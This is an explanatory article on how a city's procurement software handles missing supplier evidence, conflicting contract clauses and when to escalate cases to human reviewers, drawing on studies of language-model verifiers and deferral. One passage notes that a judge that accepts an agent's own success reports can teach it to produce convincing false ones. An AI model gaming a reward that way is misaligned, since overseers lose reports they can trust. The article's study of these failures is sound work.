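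The city's purchase has no rival bidders yet, so an email to the supplier gives nobody an unfair advantage. If the procurement director responds to the price breach by ordering a competition, the software would have to give every bidder with the same gap in its evidence the same chance to fill it, on the same terms. Software is better suited to this than a busy clerk who knows some of the suppliers.

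Some requests for evidence may eventually become unnecessary. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the EU's three main procurement directives with one regulation. According to the Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*, linked purchasing platforms would let buyers run automated eligibility checks on companies, and small firms would enter their essential data only once. The Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the text. If the platforms work as planned, suppliers will forget fewer documents, but more will be missing because one public database failed to send data to another. Suppliers should not be penalized for these failures, which they can neither see nor fix.

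### Counting a gap as a failure

When the deadline passes without a certificate, many systems record a failure. SAURON does this openly. Its investigator, a language model, cannot abstain. It must mark each requirement as met or unmet, and one that it cannot verify counts as unmet. The verdict then carries a marker for missing evidence and a note on exactly what is missing or wrong, which people review. A requirement also gets this verdict and marker if the search budget runs out first, though Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that running out of budget does not establish a violation.

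Using GPT-5.6 Sol, SAURON disagreed with the human labels on 65 of 2,586 requirements from 100 recorded tasks done by a personal-assistant agent. All but three of these disagreements were about how to read the requirement, not what the evidence showed. This is a strong result for checking evidence, but it barely tests the negative default, because the human annotators had access to the full record and every requirement was labelled either met or unmet. The scoring also counted any abstention as an error, so a verifier that correctly reported "cannot tell" would have lost marks.

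The case for a negative default is mainly about incentives. The supplier controls the certificate and can produce it far more easily than the city can investigate. If a missing certificate counted in the supplier's favour, a company with a bad security record would do best to send nothing. Sanayei and colleagues raise the same concern about AI training, where verdicts like SAURON's can serve as rewards. A judge that accepts an agent's own reports of success may reward convincing false ones, and the agent can learn to produce more of them.

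A negative default also risks less harm when a wrong approval would expose residents' records and a wrong refusal would delay a purchase. For other purchases, refusal may do more harm than approval, such as when a city refuses an ambulance contract over a late form.

The main argument against the default is that it records an unverified finding. A supplier may have a current certificate that it did not show. If the supplier is recorded as having none, the error could follow it into its next bid if another department's software reads the record. The default also hides the city's own faults. If 30 suppliers in a row fail the same check, the most likely explanation is a broken connection or a badly worded request, but a report that shows 30 failures looks like 30 poor suppliers. SAURON's note to human reviewers helps because it includes the question of whether the requirement itself was at fault.

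Much of this disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof, meaning who loses if nobody can establish the fact. A supplier that wants public money can reasonably be required to show that it qualifies, and an authority that accuses a supplier of fraud should have to prove it. Treating any claim that lacks evidence as unproved can respect both principles, if each rule states the claim that needs proof. Some requirements in SAURON describe bad behaviour, so "met" means that the behaviour occurred, and leaving such a requirement unmet for lack of evidence protects the agent. When evidence is missing, "the supplier holds a certificate" and "the supplier submitted a forged certificate" should both count as unproved, which stops the purchase without accusing the supplier of forgery.

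### What happened when people did not answer

A mismatch in E-Verify, the US government's system for checking whether new employees may work in the country, is provisional. If an employee's details don't match government records, the employer has to tell the employee, who can contest the result. An employee who contests it has eight working days to contact the Social Security Administration or the Department of Homeland Security, where staff can correct a record or ask for documents. The employer may not dismiss the employee over the mismatch while the case is open.

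In the figures the government has published over the years, E-Verify automatically confirmed more than 98% of workers. About two in every thousand received a mismatch, contested it and were then confirmed. Most of the other mismatches ended without confirmation, and E-Verify treats an uncontested mismatch as final. These totals combine people who had no right to work with people who had it but who never heard about the mismatch, or who found another job before resolving it. A low rate of successful challenges therefore doesn't show that the remaining results were right.

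Michigan's unemployment agency treated a missing reply as evidence of fraud. Between 2013 and 2015, its software, MiDAS, compared benefit claims with employers' records. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, and it could automatically issue a finding of fraud if the claimant did not answer within ten days. The state then demanded the money back with heavy penalties. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking because they no longer claimed benefits.

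In its own review, completed in 2017, the agency reversed about 85% of some 40,000 fraud findings that the software had made alone and 44% of roughly 22,600 in which a person had played some part. The reversal rate for software-only findings was 93% in an earlier, smaller review.

MiDAS had the problem that Canale describes. It could not tell a claimant who had committed fraud and chose not to answer from an honest claimant who had never seen the questions. This may also explain part of the 44%, because staff who saw only a discrepancy and an unanswered questionnaire had little more to go on than the software. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap between 85% and 44% does not measure the effect of human involvement. But 44% is far too high to assume that adding a person fixes a bad default.

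The two systems differ more in what a non-answer could lead to than in their technology. MiDAS turned a non-answer into a finding about a person's honesty. E-Verify also ends with a decision against the worker, and losing a job is serious, but the finding is only that the government could not confirm the right to work. The city's software should stay closer to E-Verify. A supplier that ignores two requests for a certificate can lose the sale, but the software should not conclude that the supplier lied about its security. Before the supplier loses the sale, the city should have some sign that the request arrived, such as a delivery receipt or a telephone call.

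### Deciding with the gap still open

If the supplier still hasn't produced the certificate and the stakes justify the security officer's time, the case can go to the officer. Refusal is one option, but Canale's set of possible decisions includes two others that suit missing evidence: suspension until a prerequisite is met, and approval with reservations, which keeps conditions attached. Either is more honest than a plain yes or no, but only if the condition stays on record until somebody acts on it.

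When several models handle a case in turn, a warning that a claim is unverified may be lost before the decision. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tested a chain in which one small language model summarised a request, a second compressed the summary for storage, and a third decided whether to approve the request. Some requests rested on claims that were marked as unverified. With the marker intact, the deciding models approved almost none of the 40 risky requests. After the summary and compression, they approved between 57% and 81%, depending on the model.

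While the marker was visible, the deciding models also rejected many of the 16 safe requests, and one model rejected all of them. They tended to refuse anything marked "unverified", whether or not the unverified claim mattered. When the chain had removed the marker, adding a standard tag to the end of the text lowered approval of risky requests by 15 to 27 percentage points, but approval stayed well above its level with the original marker. The models were small and dated, and newer ones may preserve such warnings better, but a city doesn't need to rely on that. It can store "certificate not shown" in a separate field that no model may rewrite, and have a rule engine block the signature while the field is set.

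The security officer can then approve the purchase without losing track of the gap. For example, the city could sign on condition that the supplier delivers a valid certificate within 60 days and that no resident's records go onto the system until the certificate arrives. Someone has to be responsible for tracking that condition. If that person changes jobs and the certificate is still missing on day 61, the software should still block live data.

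## Conflicting clauses: which rule prevails and who may say so

Before a city lawyer rules on where the supplier may keep backups, someone should check that the main contract and the annex really conflict, because software can mistake several harmless combinations of clauses for a conflict.

### Real and apparent conflicts

Small changes in the wording would turn the city's problem into a different one.

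| Main contract | Annex | Type of problem | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, including backups, stays in the country | The supplier may store backups abroad | Conflict | A ruling on which clause governs |
| Data stays in the country except where the annex allows otherwise | The supplier may store backups abroad | Exception | The annex governs backups, so nobody needs to rule |
| "Customer data" stays in the country, with no definition | The supplier may store backups abroad | Ambiguous word | A ruling on whether "customer data" includes backups |
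| All data, including backups, stays in the country | A 2024 annex allows foreign backups, but a 2026 annex replaced it | Outdated version | Using the 2026 annex |
| All data, including backups, stays in the country | Backups must be at least 300 km from the main site | Two rules that the supplier can obey together | A domestic site 300 km away |

If the city's contract defines data to include backups, as in the first row, the clauses conflict over whether the supplier may send a backup abroad. The annex permits foreign backups but does not require them, so the supplier can comply with both clauses by keeping every backup in the country. If the annex required a foreign copy, the supplier could not comply with both. Until the lawyer rules, the city can ask the supplier to keep backups in the country. This is only a stopgap, because the supplier may have based its price on cheaper storage abroad.

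Software can also mistake an omission for a conflict. Sullivan (2024), in slides on US federal contracts, cites a construction clause that treats a detail in the specifications but not in the drawings as if it appeared in both. The specifications prevail only where the two differ. Similarly, an annex that sets out a backup schedule without mentioning location does not contradict the main contract.

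### Four XACML methods, four different outcomes

In XACML, the policy writer chooses a combining algorithm, which reduces the results of several policies to one. Suppose a programmer enters the main contract as a policy that denies storing city data abroad, and the annex as a policy that permits storing backups abroad. The supplier then asks to store a backup in a foreign data centre. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) defines the algorithms below.

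| Algorithm | How it works | Result for the foreign backup | What the result hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | One denial outweighs any permission | Deny | The annex permits the backup |
| Permit-overrides | One permission outweighs any denial | Permit | The main contract forbids the backup |
| First-applicable | The first policy to reach a decision settles the matter | Deny if the contract comes first, permit if the annex does | Reversing the list would reverse the answer |
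| Only-one-applicable | The engine gives an answer only if exactly one policy applies | Indeterminate | The cause could be a conflict, a harmless overlap or an error |

In OASIS's pseudocode for deny-overrides, the engine may evaluate the policies in any order and stops at the first denial. One product might therefore log that the annex permits the backup, while another logs nothing about the annex.

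Only-one-applicable is the only one of the four that doesn't select a prevailing policy when several apply. It returns "indeterminate" instead, even if the policies agree, as they would if a city ordinance and the main contract both forbade foreign backups. XACML also returns "indeterminate" when a fact is missing, so this result alone doesn't show whether a case needs the lawyer or the clerk.

*A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (Margheri, Masi and colleagues, 2016) describes a policy language with an option that suits the city better. Under "weak consensus", the engine returns indeterminate if some policies permit the request and others deny it. The ordinance and the contract would produce a plain denial, and the contract and the annex would produce indeterminate. Policy writers can also make the engine evaluate every policy, even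 after the outcome can no longer change. This takes longer, but the engine always reaches the annex. Errors can still produce an indeterminate result, so the city would need to record the cause separately.

A city can also check its policies for conflicts before using them. *Detecting Incompleteness, Conflicting and Unreachability XACML Policies using Answer Set Programming* (Ramli, 2015) uses a logic solver to find policies that conflict, such as those of two departments, so that their writers can reconsider them.

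The same method finds "unreachable" policies, which never affect the outcome and which Ramli considers safe to remove. Under deny-overrides, the annex policy is unreachable because the contract always overrides it. Deleting the policy from the software would change no results, but the annex would still be part of the signed agreement, and the supplier could still rely on it. The city's lawyers should therefore review an unreachable clause before a programmer deletes it.

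### Exceptions in Catala

Catala is a programming language for turning law into code, which Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced in 2021. Statutes often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another, and Catala keeps that structure. Its basic expression can be written as

⟨e₁, …, eₙ | j :- c⟩

where e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions, j is the condition for the general rule and c is the general rule's result. The program evaluates the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, its value is the result. If none applies, the program returns c when j is true and an empty value when j is false. If two or more apply, the program stops with a conflict error.

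Suppose the general rule is that data stays in the country, and the programmer enters the annex as an exception for backups. The program allows the foreign backup without error. Suppose another schedule requires health records to stay in the country in every form, and the programmer enters it as a second exception. A backup that contains health records triggers both exceptions, so the program stops. A lawyer can then decide that the health-records rule limits the annex, and the programmer can record that ranking.

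The program therefore raises an error only for conflicts that nobody has ranked. A programmer who enters the annex as an exception to the main contract has decided the city's original dispute in the supplier's favour, perhaps without realising it. Catala makes such choices easier to check because the code sits beside the legal text it implements. If the programmer enters the two clauses as exceptions without ranking them, the program stops when a case triggers both, which is the right result until the lawyer has ruled. But the first such case may come years after the city signs the contract.

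### Higher, later and more specific rules

Lawyers have three traditional maxims for choosing between rules. A higher rule prevails over a lower one (*lex superior*), a later rule over an earlier one (*lex posterior*), and a specific rule over a general one (*lex specialis*).

The first maxim would settle the city's question if a statute required residents' data to stay in the country, because a statute outranks both clauses. Without such a statute, it does not help much, because the contract and its annex belong to the same agreement. The second doesn't help if the parties signed both on the same day. The third seems to favour the annex, because backups are only one kind of data. But the city's lawyer could reply that the main contract's definition of data also expressly mentions backups.

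The maxims can also contradict each other, for example when an older rule is more specific than a newer one. Lawyers can weigh them as arguments, but software that always applies them in a fixed order settles a legal dispute without flagging it for the reviewer.

A rulebook can avoid some of this by stating which part prevails. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs purchasing by US federal agencies, is being completely rewritten. Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul*, which covers commercial products and services, takes precedence over the other parts wherever they are inconsistent with it. Software can apply that order of precedence without judging which rule is more specific.

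The FAR overhaul also shows why software should not simply prefer the latest date. HHS (2026), the US health department, tells its contracting staff to follow the overhaul's text instead of the codified text for several parts of the FAR. The overhaul's Part 8 dates from August 2025, but the official website gives the codified FAR an effective date of March 2026. A program that chose the newer date would apply the text HHS has told its staff not to use. The software needs the department's instruction as well as both versions of the rules.

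### Contracts that rank their own documents

Many contracts include an order-of-precedence clause, which ranks the documents in case they disagree. The codified US federal text for negotiated contracts is FAR's *52.215-8 Order of Precedence* (1997). It ranks them as follows, from highest to lowest:

1. the schedule, which covers matters such as items, prices and delivery, but without the specifications
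2. representations and instructions
3. the contract's clauses
4. exhibits, attachments and other documents
5. the specifications

FAR's *52.214-29 Order of Precedence* (1986) gives the same order for sealed bidding. The FAR does not bind a city, but a city could copy the ranking. If the data-location requirement were among the contract's clauses and the annex counted as an attachment, the requirement would prevail and backups would stay in the country. If the requirement were in the specifications, the annex would prevail. The result depends on where the requirement appears, which a reviewer can't see from a verdict that names only the prevailing document.

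A clause for utility contracts, FAR's *52.241-2 Order of Precedence* (1995), comes closest to the city's situation. Under it, the contract's own terms, including its specifications, prevail over any exhibit and over the supplier's rules. With that wording, the city's main contract would prevail no matter where in it the requirement appeared. Sullivan notes that commercial purchases follow a different order, so a federal agency buying the same records system might need that one.

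Officials also have to check which wording their contract contains. The law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that virtually all federal agencies have adopted the overhaul's model texts, though the formal rules were still proposals in September 2026. These proposals cover Part 15, which prescribes the clause for negotiated contracts, 52.215-8. The Department of Homeland Security's *FAR Class Deviation 26-08* lists the Part 15 clauses that the rewrite leaves unchanged, and 52.215-8 is not among them. Software that loads the codified clause may therefore apply a different ranking from the one the parties signed.

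A precedence clause can also override what both sides intended. The city's negotiator may have agreed to foreign backups in return for a lower price and forgotten to amend the main contract. Ranking the main contract first would then enforce that mistake. It is therefore worth showing the lawyer both clauses, and any emails about the annex, even when the ranking gives a clear answer.

### When a person must confirm a clause

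*Contract2Plan* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a system that extracts terms from supply contracts and uses them to plan orders. The system first groups terms by supplier, part, type of term, scope and period, so that only terms about the same thing can conflict. For example, an annex that covered only the city's test system would not conflict with a rule about live records. If terms in a group conflict, the system checks their dates, then any wording that amends an earlier document, and then the type of document.

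Agarwal ranks a signed addendum above the main agreement, and the main agreement above an email. The FAR ranks attachments below contract clauses. The city's annex would therefore prevail under Agarwal's ranking but not under the FAR's. Both rankings are reasonable, because an addendum usually changes an agreement and an attachment usually fills in its details. A file named "Annex B" could be either, so the lawyer has to decide which it is before applying a ranking.

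If the ranking doesn't settle which term prevails, Contract2Plan combines the terms automatically only when a cautious choice is sure to comply. For example, if the main agreement sets a minimum order of 100 units and an addendum sets 150, an order of 150 meets both, though it may be more than the buyer needs. Agarwal allows the same approach for lead times, capacity limits and how often the buyer may order.

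The system must refer exceptions, carve-outs and approvals to a person with a narrow question, such as which addendum governs the minimum order for a particular part in a given region after a given date. It also blocks any extracted term that it can't trace to a passage in the documents.

The permission for foreign backups is a carve-out, so under these rules a person would have to confirm it. Even the seemingly cautious choice of keeping all backups in the country could break another city rule, if one requires a copy far enough away to survive a regional disaster. The software could ask the lawyer, "Does the annex's permission for foreign backups override the data-location clause for this purchase?" This is much easier to answer than "Is this contract compliant?"

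Agarwal simulated 500 small planning problems to estimate the cost of misread contract terms. Plans based on unverified terms cost $142.33 more on average than verified plans, or 5.4% of the average optimal cost. The largest difference was $2,242.22, and 16.6% of the unverified plans broke a minimum-order rule. This supports checking extracted terms, because a few errors were far more expensive than the average. But the simulation did not test whether the precedence rules choose the right document or whether people answer the system's questions correctly.

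### Tests that reward escalation, and tests with wrong answers

The conflict tasks in the Policy-as-Skill experiments made conflict detection look easy because "needs review" was the right answer to every one. The fixed-rule controller that Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested could therefore get full marks without distinguishing a real conflict from an exception or an outdated annex.

Over all 600 tasks, which also covered policy questions, compliance checks and risk classification, the controller changed 401 of the model's decisions. It corrected 181 wrong decisions, made 137 right ones wrong and replaced 83 wrong decisions with other wrong ones. The net gain of 44 correct decisions came entirely from conflict detection. On the other 450 tasks, accuracy fell from 58.2% to 48.2%. The researchers had also used earlier results on the same tasks to develop the controller, so it might do worse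 on new ones. The policies were short research samples, and a single expert chose the right answers.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend fixed rules only where a policy is precise, such as when it explicitly prohibits something or requires escalation. That seems sensible, but a routing rule for conflicts needs a harder test. The city could write variants of the same purchase, as in the table of real and apparent conflicts, and count the conflicts the software misses and the harmless cases it escalates.

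The reference answers in such a test also need checking. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine public benchmarks on applying written policies and found reference answers that violated those policies. In RuleArena Tax, the instructions for one line of a form require the taxpayer to enter zero if the result is negative, but the reference program carried forward −$1,090. A taxpayer who owed $703 therefore appeared to be due a refund of $387, and the benchmark would have marked a model wrong for following the instructions. Restoring the rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

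Faulty scoring can do even more damage. One scorer deleted decimal points, so it read an answer of $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and rejected it. When Xiao and Cai corrected the scorer for 96 tax cases, the share of accepted answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models, though the answers had not changed. In another benchmark, a scheduling task allowed at most an hour between requests, but the program that checked the schedule allowed 24 hours.

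These errors were fairly easy to correct because the written instructions were clear, but others had no obvious correction. PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark for judging whether an AI agent's actions broke a policy, contains 279 groups of identical inputs with opposite labels. As in Canale's proof, no system that gives the same answer to the same input can match all these labels. In ShARC, a benchmark of questions about rules, two identical inputs have different reference answers, "No" and a request for clarification. Xiao and Cai leave such cases unresolved because the inputs do not show which answer is right.

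The audit reports selected defects, so it doesn't show how common errors are in policy benchmarks. Still, a city that tests its software on past decisions should record which clause supports each answer. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a mismatch is the software's mistake or the earlier reviewer's.

### When the same conflict comes back

The lawyer's ruling on the records system does not change the supplier's standard annex. When another department buys from the same supplier, the two clauses will conflict again, and a different lawyer may reach the opposite conclusion. After a few years, the city's records could, like PolicyGuardBench, contain identical cases with contradictory decisions.

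The routing rule should therefore send each purchase to a lawyer who can decide it, and notify the policy owner when the same pair of clauses conflicts a second time. To detect the repeat, the software has to identify clauses by document, number and version, because two reviewers may describe the same conflict in different words. The policy owner, probably the head of the city's legal office, can then add a precedence clause to the standard contract or refuse the supplier's annex in future purchases.

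The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, revised the order of precedence for suppliers' standard agreements. The Federal Register (2018) records objections to the new order. Some commenters pointed out that an unusual warranty in the government's terms would now outrank a company's standard one, and they raised similar concerns about software ownership and limits on liability. One argued that the preference for government terms seemed to contradict existing law. A contracting officer settling a single purchase could not have changed the order for every GSA contract, and would probably not have heard from the other suppliers affected.

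The policy owner can't replace the case reviewer, because revising a standard contract may take months and the department needs an answer on its purchase. Until the owner acts, the lawyer's ruling should apply only to that purchase, and the city should record it under the two clauses it concerns. If the owner later adopts the opposite reading, the city can find the contracts it signed under the lawyer's reading and check where their backups are stored.

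## When a case is worth a reviewer's time

Unlike the purchase of the records system, most of what the city's software checks is routine, such as whether an invoice matches its contract, and the software usually gets it right. Having a person recheck every invoice would cost more than many of the mistakes. Whether an invoice is worth a reviewer's time depends on how likely the software is to be wrong, what a mistake would cost, and what the review would cost.

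### The escalation threshold

Let p be the probability that the software's decision is right, c the cost of a review and w the cost of a wrong decision. If the software acts alone, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)w. If it escalates the case to a reviewer who is always right, the cost is c. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

c < (1 − p)w, or equivalently p < 1 − c/w.

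Suppose a review costs $40 and a wrong payment costs $1,000. The threshold for paying without review is then a 1 − 40/1,000 = 0.96 chance of being right. If the software has a 90% chance of being right about an invoice, paying it without review costs $100 on average in errors, so the $40 review is worth it. At 98%, the average cost falls to $20, and the software should pay the invoice without review.

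Reviewers also make mistakes. If they err in 3% of cases, each escalation costs $40 plus an average of $30 in mistakes, and the threshold falls to 1 − 70/1,000 = 0.93. In general, the threshold is 1 − c/w − e, where e is the reviewer's error rate. The 3% is an assumption, and the city should replace it with the rate it measures among its own reviewers.

| Cost of a wrong decision | Threshold if the reviewer never errs | Threshold if the reviewer errs in 3% of cases |
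|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| $1,000 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| $10,000 | 0.996 | 0.966 |

In the last row, the reviewer's mistakes cost $300 per case on average, far more than the $40 review. When mistakes cost this much, the city would gain more from a slower, more careful review than from a cheaper one.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the optimal "reject option", which lets a classifier decline to answer, to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. David Madras and colleagues (2018) and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag (2020) later worked on "learning to defer", which trains a system to choose between predicting and passing the case to an expert.

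The formula covers only cases the software is allowed to decide. The city's price breach goes to the procurement director regardless of the software's confidence that the price exceeds the limit.

### What language models do when nobody states the costs

A language-model agent also has a threshold, even if nobody has set one. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured this threshold in eight models. The models predicted recorded human decisions or behaviour, such as whether a lender approved a loan, whether a guest kept a hotel booking or whether readers found a comment toxic. With each case, a model received a simple statistical rule and its accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

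All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's results to find its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half its cases. A higher threshold means more escalation. Since the optimal threshold is 1 − c/w, each implicit threshold corresponds to a ratio of error cost to review cost.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it |
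|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | About 2 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | About 2 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | About 5 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | About 7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | About 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | About 12 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted line still predicts escalation in more than half of cases when accuracy is perfect. For the city's invoices, an error costs as much as 25 reviews. GPT-5-mini would let through far too many doubtful invoices, and Mixtral 8x7B would escalate many that were almost certainly right. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its threshold. For example, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano come from the same family, but their thresholds differ by 38 percentage points.

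The models' estimates of their own accuracy were also wrong. To infer these estimates, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the statistical rule and compared the new escalation rate with the earlier ones. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%), the estimate was higher than the model's real accuracy. On average, GPT-5-mini's estimate was 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but it was underconfident by as much as 38 points on some loans and overconfident by as much as 27 on some comments.

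Overconfidence has the same effect as a lower threshold. If a model overstates its chance of being right by five percentage points, a threshold of 0.96 works like one of 0.91, and the city pays for mistakes in cases it meant to send to a reviewer.

Stating the costs helped, mainly when the model could also reason before answering. In these tests, a wrong decision cost four times as much as a review, so the right confidence threshold was 75%.

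| What the model received | Qwen3.5-9B: right choices | GPT-5-mini: right choices |
|---|---|---|
| Neither costs nor extra reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extra reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B (trained it further) on worked examples of the cost calculation. It made the right choice in at least 98.3% of cases in every test, including on film recommendations, which were not in its training examples. But when they removed the statistical rule, its score fell to about 84%. The model invented an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. When an error cost four times as much as a review, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

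This drop matters more for the city than the near-perfect scores, because ordinary code can compare a probability with 0.96, but invoices don't include a probability and a trustworthy one is hard to get. These models are no longer current, and newer ones will have different thresholds, so the city would have to remeasure the threshold whenever it changed models.

### Scores that do not measure accuracy

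Many systems attach a score to each answer and escalate everything below a cut-off. The formula works with such a score only if the score is calibrated.

*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows that the same cut-off score can produce very different workloads for reviewers. Yorke had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups that differed in details such as the instructions and the output format. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but a rule that sent every answer scoring below 0.99 to a person would have flagged 0.9% of answers in one set-up and 41.0% in another. Part of the problem was how the software extracted the score. It used the model's probability for a topic code at one point in the output, and when the model wrote out its reasoning first, that point could come before the final answer. No reviewers took part,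 so the study doesn't measure how many errors they would have caught.

Instead of using scores, some organisations run several set-ups and escalate the cases on which the set-ups disagree. This can also miss errors. In Yorke's results, all eight set-ups agreed on an answer that differed from the human coders' on 191 questions, about one in six. When all eight agreed, accuracy was only 79.0%. Disagreement is a good reason to escalate a case, but agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right, especially when every answer comes from the same model.

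A city can calibrate its scores by having people check a random sample of past invoices and recording how often the software was right at each score. It should do this with the set-up it plans to run, because each of Yorke's eight set-ups would have needed a different cut-off.

### Inconclusive verdicts and escalation

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of hospital records. They treated inconclusive verdicts and escalation as separate questions. One audit asked whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The possible verdicts were yes, no, indeterminate for lack of data, and indeterminate because the case was medically ambiguous. If the record lacks a necessary blood test, the right verdict is indeterminate for lack of data.

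Each system's verdict came with a confidence level, and the software escalated every case below a cut-off, regardless of the verdict. Chatrath and colleagues set a target for the share of final decisions that had to be right, then looked for the cut-off that met it with the least review. They assumed that reviewers would get 90% of escalated cases right. Because this method doesn't require an estimate of what a mistake costs, it suits an organisation that can only say how many mistakes it will tolerate.

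GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy by themselves, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But with an accuracy target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, it was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4.

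The percentages also depend on how finely a system grades its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and no cut-off between them met the target without sending every case to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax M3 and a better confidence signal, but it needed review on 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax M3, because its nearest usable cut-off overshot the target. The comparison between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 is still good evidence that accuracy doesn't determine the workload, but the ten-point gap could shrink or grow at another target.

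Chatrath and colleagues also tried a rule that escalated every indeterminate verdict, along with any yes or no below the confidence cut-off. Across 496 combinations of system and target, this rule sent an average of 48.9% of cases to review, compared with 53.0% for the rule based on confidence alone, although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. It sent fewer cases because an indeterminate verdict was a useful warning that the system had made a mistake. The systems' indeterminate verdicts were right only 49.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for their yes and no verdicts.

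That result depends on how often a system's inconclusive verdicts are wrong. If the city's software reports that the file holds no security certificate, it is probably right, and a review would add little. If it reports that two clauses are too ambiguous to interpret, a lawyer may well find them clear. The city should measure how often each kind of inconclusive verdict is right before deciding which kinds to escalate.

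The share of cases sent to review also depends heavily on how accurate reviewers are assumed to be. When Chatrath and colleagues lowered the reviewers' accuracy from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases under review rose from 53.0% to 76.3%. Each review corrected fewer mistakes, so more reviews were needed to reach the fixed target, which ignores cost. Under the cost formula, a less accurate reviewer should instead receive fewer cases, because each review is worth less. A city that uses a target should therefore also calculate what each corrected mistake costs, since it may be paying hundreds of dollars to prevent a $50 error.

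### Testing the threshold on new cases

A cut-off often looks better on the cases used to choose it than on later ones. Chatrath and colleagues therefore chose each cut-off on 375 cases and tested it on the other 375. They also required the target to hold at the lower end of the statistical margin of error. One system, GLM-5.2, reached 76.2%, just above the target, with only 10.9% of cases sent to review. But the lower end of its margin was 72.5%, so it did not qualify.

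*VERA-8B* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes a small language model that looks for audit risks, such as weak internal controls, in the reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The system decides a filing automatically only if its calibrated score leaves one possible answer and its output passes a check of the supporting evidence, and it sends all other filings to a person.

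On 310 test filings, the system sent 52 (16.8%) to review and decided 258 itself. It got five of those 258 wrong (1.94%). All 182 filings it cleared automatically were cleared correctly, so the five errors would be among the 76 it flagged, an error rate of about one in 15. The cost threshold applies to each case's own chance of error, so some automatic decisions may deserve review even when the average error rate is low.

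Liu and Chen also required a statistical guarantee on how often the system would wrongly decide a case by itself. The evidence did not meet the required bound, so they issued no certificate. They had only 99 filings for calibrating the system's uncertainty. Even with no errors in 99 cases, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. The results on the test set are encouraging, but an organisation that needed a guarantee would have to collect more cases before relying on the system.

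### When a review could change the decision

A reviewer may know more than the software and still not improve the decision. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) compare the best choice after the reviewer has given an opinion with the choice the software would have made alone. The gain is the difference in the two choices' expected results given that opinion, and it is zero if the choices are the same. The value of a review is the average gain over all the opinions the reviewer might give.

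Suppose the software estimates a 50% chance that a supplier's backups are adequate. A reviewer is equally likely to give a favourable opinion, which would raise that chance to 75%, or an unfavourable one, which would lower it to 25%. The table shows the best decision at each probability and its expected cost, excluding the cost of the review.

| | Either mistake costs $1,000 | Wrong approval costs $1,000, wrong refusal $200 |
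|---|---|---|
| Before review | Approve or refuse: $500 | Refuse: $100 |
| After a favourable opinion | Approve: $250 | Refuse: $150 |
| After an unfavourable opinion | Refuse: $250 | Refuse: $50 |
| Average after review | $250 | $100 |
| Value of the review | $250 | $0 |

The reviewer provides the same information in both columns. In the second column, the city should approve only if there is more than an 83% chance that the backups are adequate, but even a favourable opinion puts that chance at only 75%. The city would refuse whatever the reviewer said, so it should save the $40.

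The simple threshold gives the wrong result in this case. Refusal has a 50% chance of being right, and a wrong refusal costs $200, so the threshold is 1 − 40/200 = 0.80 and the case would be escalated. But the formula is based on the reviewer finding the right answer, and this reviewer's opinion only changes the probabilities. The review could change the decision if the reviewer were more reliable, so that a favourable opinion raised the chance that approval is right to 95%.

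Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists and an AI model had read for five conditions. For each radiologist, they treated the majority view of the other four as the right answer. When all mistakes counted equally, a radiologist's opinion often changed the best decision. Shah and colleagues then kept the same radiologists and images but counted a false alarm as five times as bad as a missed condition. Among the tenth of cases in which the radiologist disagreed most with the model, the share where the review had an estimated value of zero rose from 11.2% to 97.4%.

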